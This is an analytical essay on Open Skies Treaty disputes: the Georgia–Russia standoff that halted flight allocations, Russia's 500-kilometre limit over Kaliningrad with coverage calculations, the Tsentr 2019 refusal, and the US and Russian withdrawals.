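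In spring 2018 Russia offered to accept flights in the strip again. Graef dates the offer to March, while the Russian ministry dates it to April. Russia reserved the right to revisit the decision and would make it permanent only if Georgia accepted Russian flights "in good faith". Some members began to criticise Georgia for continuing to refuse Russian flights.

Grigalashvili calls the offer part of a "two-sided game", because on 24 April, a day after Russia addressed the OSCC, the Russian Foreign Ministry published a paper defending the restriction as lawful. The offer and the paper are compatible, since a government can stop using a right it still claims. Her stronger objection is that once Georgia had approved the distribution, it could no longer refuse the Russian flight, whereas Russia could close the strip again. No one could test the offer while there were no regular flights.

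The halt ended when Russia did not request a flight over Georgia for 2019, and the OSCC adopted the 2019 distribution on 22 October 2018. Agenda.ge's *Russia makes temporary concessions to Georgia in OSCE aerial surveillance programme* (2018) credits international support for Georgia, while the Russian ministry credits its own "responsible approach". Spitzer points to Russian and US spending on new aircraft and cameras. The general in charge of Russia's treaty inspections had sounded optimistic at the closing dinner of the September 2018 certification event.

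The first regular flight since 2017 was an American one over Russia on 21 February 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *Open Skies Treaty Flights Resume in 2019* (2019). In April Sweden, Germany and the United States planned a joint flight that would enter the strip. Russia refused that part of the route because Georgia had not met its condition.

### Why one refusal stopped everyone

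Every state had a veto over the whole distribution of flights, so a dispute between Georgia and Russia over 3,400 square kilometres could ground aircraft from Canada to Russia. The states that most needed pictures of Russia could not outvote either country, and both could tolerate a halt. Georgia had no certified aircraft and made few flights. Russia lost its 42 flights over other states but was also spared 42 over itself and Belarus.

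The treaty's fallback to the previous year's distribution offered a way to end the halt. Applied to Georgia, it would have repeated the 2017 distribution, which included no Russian flight, and let everyone else fly. Russia had a reason to oppose the fallback because it would also have given Georgia what Georgia wanted.

An earlier dispute suggests that flights can continue even when the OSCC cannot make decisions. Turkey does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus and has vetoed its application to join the treaty since 2002. In January 2011 Greece began to insist that every OSCC agenda mention the application, and Turkey objected. Without an agreed agenda, the commission could not make decisions until July 2012, according to Spitzer, or July 2013, according to Graef.

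Yet the states parties made about 160 flights between December 2011 and September 2013, close to the usual rate. Whichever dating is right, the states must have divided the flights for 2012 without a formal decision, perhaps by keeping to the previous distribution. They could do this because Greece and Turkey, unlike Georgia and Russia in 2017, were not arguing about who would fly over whom.

The loss of coverage over Crimea was larger, but it did not stop other flights. In May 2014, two months after annexing the peninsula, Russia invited the other states to photograph it on flights over Russia, and named an airfield there for refuelling. The Russian ministry argued that the United States would have accused Russia of hiding its forces if it had not made the offer. That may be so, but the other states declined because accepting would have implied that Crimea was Russian.

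Crimea is about eight times the size of the Caucasus strip, and Frear considers the lack of information about Russian forces there a major cause of insecurity in the region. But each government could decline the invitation on its own, and the yearly distribution of flight quotas did not depend on it.

### Proposals that leave the regions' status open

Several writers have looked for a way to resume flights without deciding whose territory the regions are. Frear's model is the deal Russia made with Georgia before joining the World Trade Organization in 2012. The deal allows goods to cross Abkhazia through a "trade corridor", which it defines by coordinates without naming Abkhazia. A Swiss company monitors the goods at both ends. Frear suggests that Russia and Georgia could describe flight areas in the same way, with the OSCE as mediator.

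Frear also suggests that the OSCE could operate flights over the two regions themselves. A 1993 OSCE document, which nobody has yet used, allows parties that are not states to take part in such measures without affecting their status. But although Georgia could consent to such flights, it could not guarantee the aircraft's safety over land it does not control. Asking the local authorities as well would reopen the question of status.

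Richter proposes that Russia quietly stop applying the restriction, that Western states plan no flights in the strip, and that Germany take Russian observers along on a flight over Georgia. Richter assumed in June 2020 that Russia had already stopped applying the restriction, but Russia's refusal in April 2019 suggests otherwise. Georgia would also have to change its policy, because its 2012 decision bars Russian aircraft and also Russian observers on a German aircraft.

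Graef more simply proposes that Russia and Georgia return to what they did before the dispute and declare that the flights do not affect the legal status of the regions. Bell and colleagues similarly suggest that Georgia allow Russian flights in exchange for an end to the restriction, though they doubt that either government would support a status-neutral solution.

Grigalashvili rejects any concession, arguing that it would legitimise Russia's recognition of the regions. Experience suggests otherwise, since Georgia let Russian observers fly over its territory in 2009 and 2011, after the recognition, and no other state party adopted Russia's view.

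Graef's proposal therefore seems the most workable, since it needs no new institution and both governments have done most of it before. However, a declaration would not settle which side had to act first. Russia wanted its flight over Georgia before permanently lifting the restriction, and Georgia wanted the restriction lifted first. Scheduling a Russian flight over Georgia close to another state's flight through the strip might have helped, because neither side would have had to trust the other for long.

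Russia repeated its offer in May 2020, and Georgia dismissed it, as Kochiashvili reports in *Georgia dismisses Russia's offer to allow observation flights under Open Skies Treaty*. That September Graef warned that the halt could happen again in 2021. The United States was leaving the treaty and was unlikely to bid for flights, so Russia might obtain one of the four flights available over Georgia. Davis records in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that Russia and Georgia had still not reached a solution by the end of 2020.

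## The distance limit over Kaliningrad and the US withdrawal

Russia limited observation aircraft to 500 kilometres of flight over Kaliningrad per visit. No ground there was off limits, unlike the strip in the Caucasus. The United States later cited the distance limit as one of its reasons for leaving the treaty.

The Russian Foreign Ministry traces the dispute to unusually long flights between 2012 and 2014, when some states' flights from Kubinka used about 1,600 of the 5,500 kilometres allowed from there to cross Kaliningrad back and forth. The ministry complained that this tied up the region's limited airspace, disrupted its only international airport, Khrabrovo, and cost Russia a lot of money. It says it asked for restraint without success. The ministry does not name the states, but Graef reports that a zigzag Polish flight in April 2014 prompted the limit.

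The complaint about the airport is believable, because at the pace of the Czech and American flight along the Ukrainian border that month, 1,600 kilometres over Kaliningrad would take almost four hours. But Poland had good reason to look closely at the region a month after Russia annexed Crimea, and parallel passes are the normal way to photograph an area.

On 10 June 2014, according to Spitzer, Russia notified the other states parties of two changes. It named Khrabrovo as a new Open Skies airfield with a maximum flight distance of 500 kilometres. It also declared that aircraft starting from Kubinka, which had a maximum flight distance of 5,500 kilometres, could fly no more than 500 of those kilometres over the Kaliningrad region.

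### Whether the treaty allowed the limit

The dispute was about the sublimit on flights from Kubinka. The limit from Khrabrovo was not at issue, because a state may designate new airfields and set a maximum distance for each. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements and Commitments* (2020) argues that nothing in the treaty lets a state set a sublimit within an airfield's maximum distance, and that a 2004 OSCC decision forbids a state to lower that distance.

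Annex E of the treaty provides for separate limits over detached territories. According to Graef, a territory qualifies only if it is more than 600 kilometres from the mainland or if its distance from an Open Skies airfield exceeds 35 per cent of that airfield's maximum flight distance. For Kubinka, that threshold is 1,925 kilometres. Kaliningrad is less than 400 kilometres from the rest of Russia and about 1,000 from Kubinka, so it meets neither condition.

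Russia cited the 2004 decision too. The decision protects existing maximum distances and bars a state from increasing the number of flights that others need to observe its whole territory. The Russian ministry argued that the limit violated neither rule, because an aircraft from Kubinka could still fly 5,500 kilometres in total and reach any point in Kaliningrad.

Russia's argument about the number of flights has some merit. Even with a swath of 23.2 kilometres, the widest that Spitzer gives for an American camera, photographing all 17 million square kilometres of Russia would take more than 130 flights of 5,500 kilometres, and a state could spread its passes over Kaliningrad among those flights. But no government was trying to photograph all of Russia, and the usable distance from Kubinka had fallen for any government that wanted to see Kaliningrad.

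The ministry also pointed to Alaska, which is separated from the rest of the United States and has its own airfield and distance limit. It calculated that one flight could photograph 77 to 98 per cent of Kaliningrad but only 2.7 per cent of Alaska. The difference is mostly due to size, since Alaska is more than 100 times larger. Alaska is also about 800 kilometres from the nearest other state, so it meets the 600-kilometre condition that Kaliningrad does not.

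Graef concludes that Russia was stretching the treaty's wording, and that good coverage does not legally justify a sublimit. This seems right. If air traffic was the real concern, the OSCC could have changed the rule. Graef later suggested lowering the 600-kilometre threshold so that it covered places like Kaliningrad. Poland and Lithuania, the neighbours with the most to lose, would have had to consent to that change.

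### How much a 500-kilometre flight could photograph

The largest share of a region that a flight can photograph is the length of its route times the width of the swath, divided by the region's area:

share = L × w ÷ A

Kaliningrad has an area of 15,125 square kilometres. A 500-kilometre route with a 23.2-kilometre swath covers at most 11,600 of them, or 77 per cent. If low cloud forces the aircraft to fly so low that the swath narrows to three kilometres, the same route covers 1,500 square kilometres, or 10 per cent.

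| Swath | Most that 500 km can cover | Most that 1,600 km can cover | Distance needed for the whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 km (below low cloud) | 10% | 32% | 5,040 km |
| 12 km (Russian digital cameras, high altitude) | 40% | 100% | 1,260 km |
| 23.2 km (American panoramic camera, high altitude) | 77% | 100% | 650 km |

This simplified calculation ignores turns, overlap between neighbouring strips and pictures of ground outside the region, so real flights would cover less.

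The lower end of Russia's range matches the result for the widest swath. The upper end, 98 per cent, would require a swath of almost 30 kilometres. Spitzer thinks a single 500-kilometre flight could photograph the whole region only in rare conditions, with a panoramic camera at an altitude of ten kilometres and an almost cloudless sky. Reif reports that the United States estimated full coverage took about twice the permitted distance. That estimate falls between the table's figures for the two wider swaths.

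The limit therefore did the most harm in cloudy weather, when aircraft have their main advantage over satellites. With a three-kilometre swath from below low cloud, Germany's maximum of six flights a year over Russia could cover at most 60 per cent of Kaliningrad, even if all six went there. The 1,600-kilometre flights also seem less excessive, since each would have covered at most a third of the region in those conditions.

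Spitzer adds that in good weather one 500-kilometre flight could still photograph most military sites whose locations were already known. The limit mainly made it harder to search for targets whose locations were unknown, such as mobile missile launchers away from their bases. This was a real loss for Poland and the Baltic states, though much smaller than a ban on flights would have been.

### From "concern" to "violation"

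The State Department has assessed Russia's compliance with the treaty in its reports to Congress since the mid-2000s. Graef notes that from 2005 to 2017 the department never formally found Russia "in violation" in the public versions, although in some it described Russia as not in compliance with its obligations. In April 2017 the department still wrote of "serious" concerns, according to *INF Dispute Adds to U.S.-Russia Tensions* (Arms Control Today, 2017).

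Two months later, in June 2017, the United States told the OSCC that it had formally determined Russia to be in violation, as MEMRI's *Moscow Slams Washington's Concerns Over Russia's Implementation Of The Open Skies Treaty* (2017) records. The finding on Kaliningrad first appeared in an annual compliance report in April 2018.

Graef considers the new wording significant and points out that the 2018 report was the first that the Trump administration had prepared alone. Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state responsible for the subject, calls "noncompliance" a synonym for "violation" in *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020). By that definition, the department had already accused Russia of violations in 2010, when it described earlier airspace restrictions as not in compliance. But "serious concerns" is clearly a weaker phrase, and Washington had become more willing to call the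 limit over Kaliningrad a breach and retaliate, although the limit had been the same since 2014.

### Countermeasures on both sides

Observing states kept to the limit under protest. In 2017 Russia rejected three American flight plans that covered more than 500 kilometres over Kaliningrad, and the teams shortened their routes. The United States announced its response in Vienna on 26 September that year, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Washington cut the maximum flight distance over Hawaii to 900 kilometres, stopped waiving certain aviation rules for Open Skies flights, and ended overnight stays for crews at some refuelling airfields. The State Department called these steps reversible and consistent with the treaty.

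Some accounts describe the US response differently. *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) dates it to 2016 and includes restrictions over the missile defence site at Fort Greely in Alaska. The Moscow Times (2017) also mentions Alaska. The State Department's list has no distance limit in Alaska, but the Russian ministry says Elmendorf air base there was among the airfields where crews could no longer stay overnight.

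In October 2017 Russia announced "reciprocal" measures. It dropped several bilateral arrangements that had made flights easier, said it would apply its air traffic rules strictly, and ended overnight stays at three refuelling airfields for flights involving the United States. Spitzer writes that Russia closed three airfields to American flights altogether. The State Department's account, that Russia ended only overnight stays, is more likely, since the department had no reason to play down Russia's actions. Both countries' measures were still in force in 2019.

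Russia also had complaints of its own, which its Foreign Ministry listed in May 2020:

- In 2015 the United States had not provided enough stopover airfields for a Russian An-30B aircraft to reach it safely.
- The end of overnight stays made it harder for crews to fly the full permitted distance within safe working hours.
- The limit over Hawaii should have been at least 1,160 kilometres, and the treaty did not allow the United States to measure it from a refuelling airfield.
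- Over the Aleutian Islands, aircraft had to stay within 24 nautical miles of the coast.
- The United States imposed altitude limits that the treaty did not provide for.

Some of these complaints are stronger than others. Graef finds the complaint about the An-30B surprising, because Russia had never flown that short-range aircraft over the United States or Canada and planned to do so in 2015 only because its usual aircraft was under repair. The limit over Hawaii is better justified than the limit over Kaliningrad, because Hawaii is far more than 600 kilometres from the mainland. But this does not answer Russia's objection to how the United States calculated the Hawaii limit. The rule for the Aleutians is harder to judge because the State Department did not discuss it in its 2020 report.

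Both countries had settled similar disputes before. In 2016 Russia lifted altitude restrictions over Chechnya, and the United States completed the paperwork for flights over its remaining island territories, including Guam. Four Democratic senators cited Chechnya in June 2020 as evidence that diplomacy could resolve the remaining disputes too. But Russia had repeatedly asked for access to the islands, in some cases for years, before the United States completed the paperwork.

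### The refused flight over Tsentr 2019, and five extra kilometres

In September 2019 Russia refused part of a flight over Tsentr, a large military exercise it holds every four years. An American and Canadian team arrived on 16 September with a plan to fly over the Orenburg region during the exercise. Russia signed the plan the next day after two minor changes. The airspace notices it gave the team contained nothing that would affect the route.

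On 19 September, after the first part of the flight, the Russian escorts said that air traffic control would not allow the second part, due the next day. Several hours later they produced a notice dated 16 September that restricted flights within 150 kilometres of Orenburg airfield. The team offered to spend less time over the exercise, but Russia refused. The team then offered to fly at 37,000 feet, although the notice allowed aircraft to pass above 27,000 feet. Russia refused again, and the team broke off the mission.

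The Russian ministry said that with so many aircraft and air defence units taking part in the exercise, controllers could not guarantee the team's safety. Russia had offered to let the team stay beyond the usual 96 hours and fly later, but the State Department objected that the exercise in the area would have been over by then.

Russia's legal position here was weaker than on Kaliningrad. The right to observe any point has no exception for hazardous airspace, and Russia had already agreed to the plan. Danger from live firing may still have been a good reason to move the aircraft, but it does not explain why Russia rejected an altitude that its own notice left open to other aircraft.

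In February 2020 Russia let the United States, Lithuania and Estonia fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad, five more than its limit, and its Foreign Ministry called this a goodwill gesture. Even with the widest swath, the extra distance could add less than one per cent of the region to the area observed. The gesture still mattered politically because Russia had enforced the limit for over five years. The American ambassador to the OSCE, James Gilmore, called the flight "very cooperative". He also reported that Russia had said it would be less reluctant to allow flights over a major exercise, according to *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*.

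Ford was less impressed, saying that Russia treated its obligations as "guidelines or options", which it could relax or enforce as it liked. Graef could not tell whether Russia was sincere or improving its public case before an expected American withdrawal. Another, longer flight would have helped settle the question, but the pandemic stopped all flights in March.

### The American case for leaving

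Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the withdrawal on 21 May 2020. He cited Kaliningrad, the Georgian border, the refused flight over Tsentr, and Russia's naming of a refuelling airfield in Crimea, which he saw as an attempt to advance its claim to the peninsula. He said the United States might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. When reporters asked what that would take, Ford replied that it was "a fact pattern we'll have to deal with when we encounter it", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Withdraw from Open Skies Treaty*.

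Pompeo also said that Russia appeared to be using Open Skies pictures to prepare strikes on critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe with precision-guided conventional weapons. The Pentagon wrote more cautiously, in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's decision to withdraw from Open Skies Treaty*, that Russia "may use it for military targeting". Ford would not give details. He told reporters that such use was "not a violation per se", and he acknowledged in his paper that no compliance report had ever listed it as one. He pointed to Article IX, under which states may use the pictures only for the treaty's purposes. Using them to choose targets could arguably breach that clause, but the United States published no evidence that Russia had done so.

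American military leaders had voiced the same worry since 2016. Vincent Stewart, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that digital techniques could give Russia "incredible foundational intelligence" on infrastructure, bases and ports. Graef replies that the resolution limit had stayed the same since 2002 and that every member had welcomed digital cameras. Terry Benedict, a vice admiral who had run the Navy's strategic missile programme, told Congress in 2016 that the flights added only "incremental value" to Russia's other intelligence.

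A picture at 30 centimetres is good enough to locate a power station, so the resolution limit doesn't fully answer the charge. The better reply is that Russia could find one with its own satellites or commercial pictures. Marshall Billingslea, the president's arms control envoy, himself argued that the treaty was out of date because anyone could download commercial pictures in seconds. As critics told Reif and Bugos, it is hard to argue that such pictures can replace the flights and also that the flights give Russia something special.

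The United States also photographed infrastructure. A former senior official told Reif and Bugos that the United States had used the flights to study Russian railways and learn how Russia might transport nuclear warheads. Russia's interest in American infrastructure is therefore weak evidence that it planned an attack, though some of its pictures could help in planning one.

Leaving also saved the United States the remaining cost of replacing its two ageing aircraft, towards which Congress had provided 41.5 million dollars the previous year. Senator Tom Cotton, a longtime critic of the treaty, welcomed the saving.

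Congress had passed a law requiring 120 days' warning before any notice of withdrawal. The administration ignored it, arguing that the Constitution leaves such decisions to the president. Because the treaty requires six months' notice, following the law would have delayed the exit until after the next presidential term began in January 2021.

### European governments and the two exits

Russia had breached the treaty, but the US withdrawal did nothing to correct the breaches. The sublimit over Kaliningrad would stay in place for the other members, the United States would lose its flights over Russia, and Russia could still photograph American bases in Europe. Washington had claimed a "material breach" when it left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, but it did not do so when it left Open Skies.

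On 22 May the foreign ministries of France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Sweden and seven other countries said they regretted the American decision to withdraw. They said they shared the concerns about Russia, but they called the treaty "functioning and useful" and promised to keep implementing it. The German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, said that Germany, France, Poland and Britain had repeatedly told Pompeo that Russia's conduct did not justify withdrawal.

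Poland did not join the statement and stressed that efforts to bring Russia back into compliance had failed. Jens Stoltenberg, NATO's secretary general, also focused on Russia's compliance. But no ally announced that it would follow the United States out of the treaty. Even limited observation of Kaliningrad was still useful to governments without their own satellites.

The American withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020, as JURIST's *US withdraws from open skies surveillance treaty* (2020) reported. Russia had demanded guarantees that the remaining members would not pass images of its territory to Washington. In January 2021 it announced that it would also leave, and its withdrawal took effect on 18 December 2021. The treaty remained in force among the other 32 states, but they lost the right under it to fly over Russia, which most of them had joined the treaty to observe.
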